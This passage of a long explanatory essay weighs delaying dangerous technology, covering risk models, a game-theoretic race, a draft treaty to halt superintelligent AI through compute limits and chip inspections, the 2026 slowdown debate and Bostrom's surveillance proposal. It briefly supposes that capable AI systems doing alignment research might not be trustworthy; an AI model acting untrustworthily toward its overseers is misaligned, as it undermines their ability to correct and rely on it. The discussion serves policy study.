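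In the main illustration, the hazard peaks about 25 years from now and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 per cent. A leap ten years ahead would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points, and a ten-year standstill at today's hazard would lower it by about the same amount. So even if the model is right, a short pause would add little risk. If people used those ten years to cut the risk from one coming invention by more than a percentage point, the delay would lower the total risk.

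### When inventing is the dangerous part

Such a pause could be worthwhile because some of the danger is transition risk. The economist Charles Jones compares this risk to Russian roulette, in which each pull of the trigger is equally dangerous however long the player waits. If five inventions each carry a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, the chance of surviving all five is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. The total risk is 23 per cent whether they are made over ten years or a thousand, and it would be lower only if some were never made.

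Speed does matter if inventions interact. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the time, so the total risk stays the same. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard, and the risk from the five inventions rises from 23 to 40 per cent. ζ might be this high if people had too little time to learn from one invention before the next arrived. If ζ is one half, doubling the speed lowers the risk to 17 per cent. ζ could be this low if one precaution covered several dangers at once. Testing wastewater for new viruses, for example, guards against an accident at any laboratory, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

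According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, well-chosen safety policy makes speed more likely to lower transition risk. They warn that their equations exaggerate how far people can share precautions, and they don't consider this part of their work thorough.

In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of progress that minimizes risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter article, quotes a passage that qualifies this conclusion. If there is any state risk, the safest rate is above zero, but progress can also be too fast if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The article still tells executives that people escape risk by outrunning it. That does not follow, because the safest rate could be above zero and still below today's.

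Suppose an invention arrives every *T* years, and its risk is 1/*T*, so that one every 20 years carries 5 per cent. With a state risk of 0.2 per cent a year, the cumulative risk for each invention is roughly

0.002*T* + 1/*T*

The total risk is lowest when the interval *T* is about 22 years, a slightly slower pace than one every 20 years. If the state risk were only 0.05 per cent a year, the safest interval would be 45 years.

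### Safety that does not depend on technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a counterexample to their own argument. In it, the hazard equals the level of technology multiplied by a factor that shrinks over time as 1/(1 + *t*)², however fast technology advances. The factor could represent the effect of treaties, inspection systems or trust between rival governments, which may take decades to build whatever engineers do. The table shows the results for three speeds of technological advance, with time in arbitrary units.

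| Growth of technology | Cumulative risk | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
| None, *A* = 1 | 1 | 37% |
| Slow, *A* = (1 + *t*)^0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| Fast, *A* = (1 + *t*)^1.5 | No limit | 0% |

If safety keeps improving without new technology, slower development is safer, and even a permanent halt leaves a chance of lasting survival. In the real world, safety probably depends partly on new technology. Diplomats can build trust without inventing anything, for example, but inspectors do a better job with satellites.

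The argument can also fail if policy is bad. The Kuznets curve assumes that a government weighs income against safety sensibly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think real governments fall far short of this. In a 2019 forum discussion of an earlier version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that countries build dangerous technology because they fear conquest, and that this fear doesn't go away as they get richer. The United States was the world's richest large country when it built more than 30,000 nuclear warheads. Another commenter thought the paper was a simple model that shouldn't change anyone's beliefs much.

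Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply, in effect, that slowing technology lowers the total risk only if policy fails badly and for a long time. That condition is plausible, since nuclear rivalry has lasted since 1949.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the premise that humanity will eventually reach safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite his complaint that people have mostly asserted it without a strong defence. According to a forum summary of *High risk, low reward*, he finds little evidence for the assumptions that would make reducing existential risk by far the best use of resources. The summary also calls it very unlikely that anything people do today could keep the risk extremely low for a very long time. If he is right, neither speed nor delay leads to permanent safety, but delaying while the hazard is low may at least give people more time.

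### Going ahead compared with halting

Most real choices involve both kinds of risk. Suppose the world faces a state risk of 0.2 per cent a year, and that five inventions, each carrying a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, would together end that state risk.

| Course | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Make all five at once, then be safe | 23% |
| Make them over 100 years, then be safe | 37% |
| Make them over 200 years, then be safe | 48% |
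| Halt permanently: first 100 years | 18% |
| Halt permanently: first 128 years | 23% |
| Halt permanently: first 228 years | 37% |
| Halt permanently: first 1,000 years | 86% |

The halt is safer for longer than a lifetime. It becomes the riskier choice after about 128 years if going ahead would have ended the state risk at once, and after about 228 years if going ahead would have taken a century to end it. If the state risk were 0.02 per cent a year, the first figure would be almost 1,300 years.

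Taking 200 years instead of 100 could still make sense if people used the time to make the inventions safer. They would have to cut the risk of each one from 5 per cent to about 1.1 per cent to keep the total risk from rising. In general, a delay lowers the total risk if it reduces transition risk by more than it increases state risk.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) applies this reasoning to AI much more capable than humans, which could remove other risks if it did what people wanted. McAleese guesses that such an AI would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if built in 2022, and that each further year of safety research lowers this chance by about one percentage point. Natural risks add only about 0.0001 per cent a year, and Ord's estimates imply roughly 0.07 per cent a year for all risks except AI. On these figures, a year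 of delay removes far more risk than it adds. Even the decades-long halt that Scher and colleagues think might be necessary would add only a few percentage points of other risk.

But that result depends almost entirely on the guess about safety research. If the research stalled, or if nobody could do it properly without more advanced AI to study, a year of delay would do harm and no good. McAleese adds that war could make AI more dangerous. A build-up of computing power during the delay could too, because developers might make a sudden leap when they resumed.

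### Pausing science for a year

Delay also deprives people of the ordinary benefits of science. Matt Clancy (2024) measures those benefits and the danger on the same scale in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, by comparing the world as it is with one in which all science stops for a year. Clancy did this work as a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds both scientific research and work on catastrophic risks.

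The danger in the model is that more people will become able to engineer deadly viruses, which Clancy expects to begin in about 2038. A one-year pause in science delays this by a year, but it also leaves incomes 0.25 per cent lower than they would have been and health about seven months behind. An engineered virus could reach everyone within months, while people feel the losses in income and health only after about 74 years, because a discovery takes about 20 years to become a technology and another 54 to reach the average person in the world.

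Clancy explains the calculation with a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. Let *d* be the extra chance of dying each year once the danger begins. A year of science exposes both descendants to one more year of it, which costs 2*d* of a lifetime's well-being. Only the grandchild gains from the science, by 0.125 per cent through income and 0.261 per cent through health. The costs and benefits are equal when

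2*d* = 0.125% + 0.261%

so *d* is about 0.19 per cent.

The full model covers everyone, now and later, but gives less weight to the distant future because the world may change too much for past trends to apply. Pausing science breaks even at about 0.15 per cent extra mortality a year, equivalent to a pandemic that kills half of humanity every 320 years. With a more realistic treatment of health, the threshold is 0.13 per cent. If the danger is below this threshold and can't end civilization, pausing science does more harm than good.

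Clancy took estimates of the danger from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its organizers recruited 170 people, about half of them experts in particular risks and half superforecasters, who had done well at predicting short-term events. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in separate groups of experts and superforecasters, and then debated with the other side before revising their answers. The organizers also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, since nobody can check a prediction about 2100 for a long time.

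Clancy infers an extra yearly mortality of 0.002 per cent from the superforecasters' answers and 0.04 per cent from the experts'. Both are well below the break-even point, so continuing with science is the better choice on either estimate.

Extinction changes the answer because it would also destroy everything that might have come later. Clancy measures the value of that future in years of the world's present well-being, and asks how valuable it must be for a pause to be worthwhile. The ranges below come from the two ways of modelling health.

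| Whose forecasts | Yearly risk of extinction from engineered viruses | A pause is worthwhile if the future is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1 in 4,375 | 95 to 472 years |
| Superforecasters | 1 in 625,000 | 19,000 to 91,000 years |

The experts' estimate of extinction risk is about 140 times the superforecasters' estimate. Someone who values the future at 5,000 years of present well-being should therefore pause science if the experts are right and continue it if the superforecasters are right.

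Clancy thinks there is a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. People who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower risks. Those most worried about AI also gave much higher odds of disasters unrelated to AI, such as asteroid strikes, so some of them may be pessimistic in general. But only 14 of the experts specialized in biological risks, so a few answers could shift their median. And when the organizers checked some of the short-term forecasts in 2025, they found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress even more than the experts had. This matters because AI may make it easier to engineer a virus.

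A pause would also achieve nothing if scientists had already published what an attacker needs to know. And science might eventually end the danger, in which case faster science would shorten the dangerous period, much as Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue. Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly chance of a major engineered pandemic of 0.41 per cent between 2030 and 2050, and 0.13 per cent after that.

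After allowing for these possibilities, Clancy puts the chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk at about 6 per cent. Even a 6 per cent chance that the experts' figure applies is equivalent to a risk about nine times the superforecasters' figure. Clancy is reluctant to weigh such a small chance against an enormous loss because that would mean trusting the model far beyond historical experience, which is a reasonable worry about the model but doesn't reduce the risk.

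### Slowing only the dangerous part

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic result applies when all technology speeds up or slows down together. Differential technological development instead delays dangerous technologies while speeding up the ones that protect against them. They accept that this may reduce the risk from pandemics more than a general change of speed would.

Suppose a biological weapon will be possible in 10 years and a defence against it in 20, and that the risk of catastrophe in between is 1 per cent a year. Over those ten years, the total risk is about 10 per cent. If all research moved at half the speed, the weapon would arrive in year 20 and the defence in year 40, and the risk would rise to about 18 per cent. Stopping all research for five years would leave the gap at ten years and the risk unchanged. But delaying only the weapon by five years, or bringing only the defence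 forward by five, would cut the risk to about 5 per cent.

Bostrom argues that the order of inventions matters even if people will eventually make them all. If protection against a dangerous invention can't come first, a shorter gap between the two still leaves less time for something to go wrong. He would speed up tools for monitoring disease outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programmes, and have people think carefully before improving machines that make DNA. He also thinks delaying the most dangerous inventions may be worthwhile if civilization is gradually getting better at handling them.

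Like abstention, this approach works only if somebody can recognize the dangerous technologies in advance and separate them from the useful ones. But developing some technologies brings others with them. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, with elastic bands connecting some of the balls. Vaccine research, for example, can reveal how a virus evades the immune system. And because many people are inventing at once, one cautious laboratory can't choose the order in which technologies arrive.

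An effective defence also has to be possible. Bostrom warns that differential development can't by itself solve the problem if destruction remains easier than protection even with fully developed technology. A delay would still postpone the disaster, but preventing it would require policing or international cooperation.

Speeding up science in general is a poor way to get the defences. Clancy assumes a 2 per cent chance each year that the world changes so completely that the model no longer applies, so the dangerous period lasts about 50 years on average. Starting it one year sooner adds about 2 per cent to people's exposure. To offset this, the extra science would have to make every year of the period about 2 per cent safer. Clancy estimates that a typical year of science lowers ordinary mortality by only 0.26 per cent, so research would have to be far better at reducing extinction risk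 than at reducing other deaths, as research aimed directly at defence might be.

Clancy therefore recommends treating faster science and lower risk as separate goals with separate policies. Many governments do this with climate change, promoting economic growth while subsidizing renewable energy. This approach works less well when a single line of research causes most of the danger, and Clancy makes an exception for experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

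### Delays that pass the test

Whether a delay lowers the total risk depends on what it slows and what people do in the meantime.

| Kind of delay | When it lowers the total risk |
|---|---|
| Delaying one dangerous technology while defences advance | Usually, unless the technology would itself have removed a larger risk |
| A temporary pause to make a technology safer | If the safety gained exceeds the state risk that builds up |
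| Keeping a technology out of use while research continues | If it would raise the hazard now, and people can introduce it later without losing ground or creating new danger |
| Slowing all technology | If hurried inventions are much more dangerous, or if safety depends on institutions that need time |
| A permanent halt | For a limited time, unless the hazard keeps falling without new technology |
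| Returning to an earlier level | Only if people never rebuild, or handle the same dangers better next time |

Delaying mirror bacteria passes the test easily, because making them would not end any existing state risk. Delaying laser enrichment of uranium passes for much the same reason. AI is a harder case because it might cause a catastrophe or help prevent several others. A pause in its development passes only if the people who asked for it can reduce the risk from AI during the pause faster than the other risks add up.

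## Can everyone be made to hold back? The proposed halt to superintelligent AI

A delay can lower the total risk only if the people who might build the technology hold off. They may all agree that the world would be safer without it and still build it, because each has something to gain.

Suppose two rival governments could each build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each government values getting ahead at 20, falling behind at −20, and the survival of civilization at 1,000. Each government that builds the technology adds a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would destroy both. Each added percentage point of risk is therefore an expected loss of 10 for each government.

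| | If the rival holds back | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Value of holding back | 1,000 | 1,000 − 10 − 20 = 970 |
| Value of building | 1,000 − 10 + 20 = 1,010 | 1,000 − 20 = 980 |

A government is better off by 10 if it builds, whatever its rival does. So both build, neither gets ahead, and each ends up with 980 instead of 1,000. Neither government has misjudged anything, unlike in the unilateralist's curse. Each builds because it gets the whole benefit of its own lead, while its rival bears half of the danger.

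The result gets worse as more governments build. If ten build, the risk is 10 per cent and each ends up with 900. A government that held back alone would get 890, so it still has no reason to stop.

### When each side would rather stop

These results depend on how dangerous the builders think the technology is. If each builder added more than 2 percentage points of risk, the added danger would outweigh the value of the lead, and a government would hold back even if its rival didn't.

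Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent. Even developers who believe this may stay in the race. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building advanced AI, has indicated that he takes part because others would build superintelligence without him.

That reasoning makes sense if the first builder creates all the danger. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent whether one government builds or both do. A government whose rival is building then gets 900 by building too and 880 by holding back. If its rival has stopped, it gets 920 by building and 1,000 by holding back. Each government would therefore stop without any threat of punishment if it could reliably check that the other had stopped.

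In the original example checking isn't enough, because a government that knew its rival had stopped would still gain 10 by building. A penalty has to cancel that gain. If inspectors catch a violation with probability *p* and the penalty is *F*, building stops paying when

*p* × *F* > 10

With a 50 per cent chance of detection and a penalty of 30, the expected penalty for building is 15. Building then yields 995 if the rival holds back and 965 if the rival builds, compared with 1,000 and 970 for holding back, so holding back is the better choice either way. If inspectors catch only one violation in ten, the penalty has to exceed 100 to deter building.

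Merely shutting down a forbidden project would not deter anyone, because a government that risks only the project has no reason not to try. The example also assumes that somebody is willing to impose the penalty, and that inspectors never accuse an innocent government, a mistake that could restart the race.

### Limits on training

Bostrom mentions that a race to superintelligence could trap developers in this way. The leader might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published the most detailed current plan for avoiding that choice, a draft agreement that would limit how much computation developers may use to train an AI.

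| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² arithmetic operations | Anyone may do it without approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Developers need approval in advance and may use only listed methods |
| More than 10²⁴ | Nobody may do it |
| More than 10²³ on a model that predates the agreement | Nobody may do it |

For a run in the middle band, the developer has to show officials all the code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China must be at the site, and both must approve in writing before training starts. The coalition could make exceptions for areas such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

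The proposal sets a separate limit on older models because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of them, so governments can't stop people from using them. But extending them substantially would take many chips, which inspectors might find.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI can do than how much computation goes into it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They describe their numbers as guesses.

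### Finding the chips

The draft measures computing power in H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility, but could still use them remotely. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for forbidden training.

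A cluster of 10,000 chips would reach the forbidden level in a little over a day, but Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre of that size from its buildings and power supply. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be difficult to find. Under the treaty text, countries have 120 days to find and declare every cluster of more than 16 chips, but according to an appendix, registering the smallest is expected to take until the second year.

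China may also have between 100,000 and a million smuggled H100s, by their estimate. At the low end of that range, inspectors who found 90 per cent of them would miss about 10,000. Those chips might be scattered among many owners, but a government could try to collect them.

New chips are easier to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. But China is developing its own supply chain, so this advantage may not last.

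Inspectors would also have to tell whether chips in a declared facility are training a new model or only running an existing one. With current methods, chips must exchange data much faster to train a model than to run one, so connecting them with slow cables would prevent training but still let them run existing models. Inspectors could also measure power use and rerun some of the declared work. Secure monitoring devices inside the chips might eventually replace some of these checks, but could take two to five years to develop. If inspectors couldn't be confident about what chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

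### Limits on research

Counting chips works only while AI needs a lot of them. Each year, better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds. After five years at that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 4 × 10²¹. Someone with 16 chips could then train it in three days without anyone's permission.

The draft therefore also bans research into much better training methods, training spread across unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, could continue. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. One invention can undo years of planning, as the transformer shows. This design, which is behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold by itself.

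By the proposal's estimate, the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A footnote suggests that governments might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

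This is probably the weakest part of the plan. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people trying a different approach to AI on ordinary computers would leave little for inspectors to find. Interviews could also frighten researchers who have done nothing wrong, because the line between improving a medical model and improving AI in general is unclear.

### Enforcing the halt and ending it

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's decision. But either government could block an inspection of its own territory by withholding its consent. The draft relies on each country's intelligence agencies to watch the other.

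Penalties would usually begin with measures such as trade restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, even in a country that had never joined. Members would promise not to retaliate against such attacks if they were measured. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They say these precedents show that such measures are feasible but not that they are effective.

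The threat is least credible against the two countries most able to build superintelligence. Sanctions might deter a small state, but neither the United States nor China could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war. The main penalty either could impose on the other would be to end the agreement and resume the race. That is enough only if both governments believe a race would harm them even if they won. Scher and colleagues believe it would, so they think the two governments mainly need reassurance about each other.

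The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits after years of successful research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Both council members would have to consent to any amendment, so either could keep the halt in place.

A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still face attack if it then tried to build superintelligence. The drafters admit that holding a country to such terms is difficult. North Korea, for example, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The drafters mention the option of having the United States and China install switches that would let each permanently shut down the other's chips.

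### Objections to the agreement

The most obvious objection is that no government is about to sign the agreement. Scher and colleagues agree, and suggest starting with hotlines and information exchanges. They also admit that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could expose secrets, and that industry would bear large costs.

MIRI recommends starting with an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring that would let governments halt AI development if they chose to. Countries that disagree about a halt might still agree to build the off switch. But they would have to accept much of the inspection that a halt requires before getting any protection from it.

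Scher and colleagues oppose waiting until the danger is clearer, as others would prefer, because nobody can tell in advance when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, they argue, governments have to control how people run it as well as who trains new ones, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were probably not capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgment is now in doubt because, according to a joint statement by AI company employees, the leading companies believed by July 2026 that they could be close to automating AI research. An agreement that lets everyone keep running existing models may therefore no longer be enough.

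A short pause might be enough if AI systems could do the alignment research themselves. The drafters think this could work but call it an irresponsible gamble, because early systems might not be able to solve the problem and more capable ones might not be trustworthy. They also doubt that it is wise to rely on defences, since AI-designed weapons may be cheap to use but hard to protect against, and even a workable defence may come too late.

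*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the EA Forum, raises a problem with bans in general. If governments forbade laser enrichment of uranium, companies such as GE and Hitachi, which would use it for power stations, would obey. North Korea and Iran probably would not, so the ban would stop mostly peaceful uses. This objection is strong against a rule without inspectors but weaker against the draft agreement, which would deny chips to countries outside it. Those countries could still try to smuggle chips or make their own.

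Letting members keep their chips also creates a risk that a country might break the agreement and build superintelligence before anyone could stop it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose not to propose this because they think monitoring can work and because people would lose the use of existing AI.

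Supporters of the halt take seriously the worry that governments would abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people at a private company might end up controlling superintelligence. MIRI adds that the risk of lasting authoritarian rule is relatively low if the international community builds the off switch together. The draft agreement is less reassuring, because it gives two governments most of the power and gives no other country a veto.

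### The slowdown debate in late 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' statement, describes much the same trap as the two-player example, with every company and country under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed the statement. The number of signatures has since reached 1,171. Like MIRI's off switch, the proposal would let governments slow down without committing them to do so.

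In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to slow down. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed the call and policymakers had mixed reactions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company benefits from rules that preserve the current ranking, though that does not make the rules wrong.

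On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation that would require developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. It would also let the government block risky training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the odds by how they work. In the two-player example, this would mean lowering the 1 per cent risk that each builder adds instead of persuading anyone not to build. The proposal is more about governing how AI is built than about not building it, and Amodei opposes a general pause.

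Anthropic has also imposed some limits on itself. The newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next, and is delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's share price rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day. One morning's trading proves little, but investors evidently did not expect the limits to cost the company much.

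Anthropic's rivals had welcomed the September call, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside the company for Amodei's proposals to Congress. The politics may change in January, when, according to Parekh, Democrats take control of both houses.

Companies that voluntarily agree to slow down together may also face trouble under competition law, which normally protects customers by stopping rivals from agreeing to hold back. A law that bound every developer should avoid much of this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another.

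Even a successful agreement among the leading American companies might gain very little time. If the best Chinese models are about 90 days behind the best American ones, as estimates reported by Reuters suggest, a Chinese developer that kept going at the same speed would catch up about three months after the American companies stopped. If it then let anyone download its model, nobody could recall it.

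A pause might gain more time than that. The leading companies may have stronger unreleased models, which would make their real lead longer, and the followers might slow down without a leader to learn from. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They thought a pause by both countries, without worldwide enforcement, would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

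Amodei's proposed wait would allow some work on the next model to continue. But if the lead were only three months, a single wait of 60 to 90 days could use up most of it unless Chinese developers had a similar rule. Anthropic's 14 days would use up about a sixth.

### Watching everyone

AI is relatively easy to restrict while it depends on rare chips. If better methods eventually made dangerous AI possible on home computers, watching data centres would no longer be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and say it would be morally undesirable to try.

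Bostrom asks what governments would have to do if a dangerous technology needed only ordinary materials, as in his "easy nukes" example. Threatening to punish attackers would fail, because the people he calls the "apocalyptic residual" do not care about punishment. The police would have to stop every attack before it happened, which Bostrom calls preventive policing. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" that might make this possible.

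In this system everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI screens the recordings and forwards anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of how else a government could use the system.

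Bostrom calculates that governments could watch everyone in the world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 a person each year. For today's 8.2 billion people, that comes to about $1.15 trillion a year. He thinks governments might get the money back through lower crime. But the $140 is an assumption about future prices, and it does not include the loss of privacy.

Mistakes would be a serious problem even for an honest government. Bostrom suggests that after terrorists had destroyed a few cities, the public might accept the imprisonment of a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners, or one person in 10,000 worldwide. A system that wrongly accused one person in 1,000 would imprison about eight million innocent people.

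Bostrom thinks a general defence would require global governance strong enough to make every country comply, as well as policing within countries. One country that refused to watch its citizens could let an attacker endanger everybody, and governments themselves need restraining when they would gain by striking first. Countries might create this governance by agreement, or one superpower might impose it.

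Bostrom doubts that the world could wait to build a surveillance system until it needed one. A scientist might publish a dangerous result with only days or hours of warning, whereas building reliable surveillance would take years. Governments could build the system early and leave most of it switched off, but Bostrom admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky even if nobody intended to use it. One possible safeguard is to require approval from several independent bodies before the system can operate. He also thinks that building it carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a crisis.

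Bostrom claims that the possibility of a black ball is one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that people have to weigh this reason against the dangers. He does not conclude that governments should build the Panopticon.

### The risk of a lasting tyranny

The chief danger is that a government with this much power might never lose it. Dictatorships have ended when their subjects revolted, their officials turned on them or foreign armies defeated them. A world government that could hear every conversation would have no foreign enemies and could arrest rebels before they met. Bostrom warns that if such a government adopted a sufficiently harmful ideology, political progress might end permanently, which by his own definition would be an existential catastrophe.

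*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* goes further and argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk. To keep power for centuries, the state would have to suppress dissent, and it might blame unpopular groups for its failures. The essay cites the Khmer Rouge, which killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's people. The state would also have reason to block harmless inventions that might enrich its rivals, which could lead to permanent stagnation.

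Such a government might also develop dangerous technology. Bostrom suggests that a global institution could keep some nuclear weapons after countries had disarmed, in case one of them tried to rearm. The Panopticon depends on AI that watches everyone on Earth, and the essay describes that AI as an enormous risk in its own right. Anyone who wanted surveillance to prevent dangerous AI would have to explain why the surveillance AI was safe.

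The essay's other main argument is that a government able to solve a problem may not want to. Most countries could stop subsidizing fossil fuels, for example, but continue because the subsidies benefit powerful groups. A world government would also have powerful groups to please.

Some of this is speculation. The essay's claim that at least 15 per cent of people would strongly resist a global surveillance state is a guess, and the argument moves quickly from there to mass executions. The essay also accepts that modest international policing of nuclear weapons and a few other technologies could reduce risk with few downsides. But its central point holds even if permanent tyranny is unlikely in any given year, because tyranny is a state risk, which accumulates for as long as the surveillance system lasts. Surveillance lowers the total risk only if it prevents more risk of catastrophe than it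 adds.

### Creating the people it is meant to catch

Ćirković thinks totalitarianism radicalizes part of the apocalyptic residual. He warns that surveillance meant to catch would-be destroyers would therefore create more of them, and the greater threat would seem to justify still more surveillance. He expects some people under totalitarian rule to adopt its contempt for human life, and others to become so disappointed in humanity that they no longer care whether it survives.

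Ćirković calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after the character in Liu Cixin's novel. Red Guards beat her father to death in front of her during China's Cultural Revolution, and years later she invites aliens to invade the Earth. But her chief ally is an American billionaire radicalized by concern for other species, so Ćirković's own example includes someone who was not radicalized by totalitarianism.

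The evidence from real cases is also mixed. Ayman al-Zawahiri was imprisoned and tortured in Egypt in the 1980s, before he became a leader of Al-Qaeda, and some writers think this made him more extreme. But Aum Shinrikyo grew up in democratic Japan, and Kaczynski was an American professor. Oppression is probably one cause among several, and nobody has measured how much it contributes.

Suppose surveillance doubled the residual from 8,000 people to 16,000 but caught 99 per cent of them, so that only 160 escaped. That would be a great improvement if an attack required several hundred people, but no improvement if it required only one. Ćirković's argument is more worrying if some of those radicalized work for the surveillance system, because they could avoid it or turn it against everyone else.

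He recommends opposing totalitarian movements and trying to deradicalize people before resorting to anything like the Panopticon. But he concedes in a note that the Panopticon or something similar might be necessary if humanity is unlucky enough.

### Why an enforced ban is a kind of governance

The draft AI agreement would require trusting inspectors and whoever directs them, although a ban can look simpler than regulation because nobody has to decide who may be trusted with a technology. People would have to approve training runs, keep a list of permitted methods, grant exceptions, settle disputes and revise the rules as technology changed.

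How much governance a ban needs depends mainly on what the technology requires.

| What a builder needs | Whom the enforcers must watch |
|---|---|
| Large numbers of rare chips | Chip factories and data centres |
| Specialized skills and laboratory equipment | Certain scientists and their suppliers |
| Ordinary materials and a published method | Nearly everyone |

A technology can move down this table as it becomes cheaper and better understood. A ban that at first covers only a few hundred data centres might eventually require police to search homes. Anyone who proposes a ban should therefore say what would happen at that point, including whether enforcement would have to stop.

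Bostrom argues that extremely effective policing and global governance together would make it safe to keep developing technology, even in a vulnerable world. If so, a world able to enforce a general halt would have much less need for one, because it could allow most inventions and prevent people from misusing them. A ban would still make sense for something that might escape everyone's control even if nobody misused it, such as mirror bacteria or a superintelligence that nobody knows how to align.

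## What is lost by holding back

Even if everyone obeyed a ban, people would lose the technology's potential benefits. These might include medicines, income, protection from natural disasters, or a far better long-term future. The losses differ enormously in size, and some arise only if the ban is permanent and covers almost everything.

### Health and income

Suppose governments had responded to Joy in 2000 by giving up genetic engineering altogether, which was more than he wanted. Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca could not have made their Covid vaccines twenty years later, because all three depend on genetic engineering. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that Covid vaccines of all kinds prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year. Vaccines made by older methods would still have prevented some of those deaths. But nobody considering the ban in 2000 could have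 taken the rest into account, because nobody knew the pandemic was coming.

Golden rice, the vitamin A crop that Joy approved of, shows what might be lost by delaying one narrow technology. Scientists announced it in 2000. The Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow it in 2021, and a court there stopped them in 2024. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that the delay had already caused the loss of at least 1.4 million years of life in India. They assumed that the rice was ready and that only its opponents were holding it back. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover attributed more of the delay to breeders' difficulty in producing varieties that yielded well.

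A halt to all science would cost more, though the loss would build slowly. Clancy estimates that a single year without science would leave incomes 0.25 per cent lower. If every year without it had the same effect, incomes after a century would be about 22 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been.

### Superintelligence and people alive today

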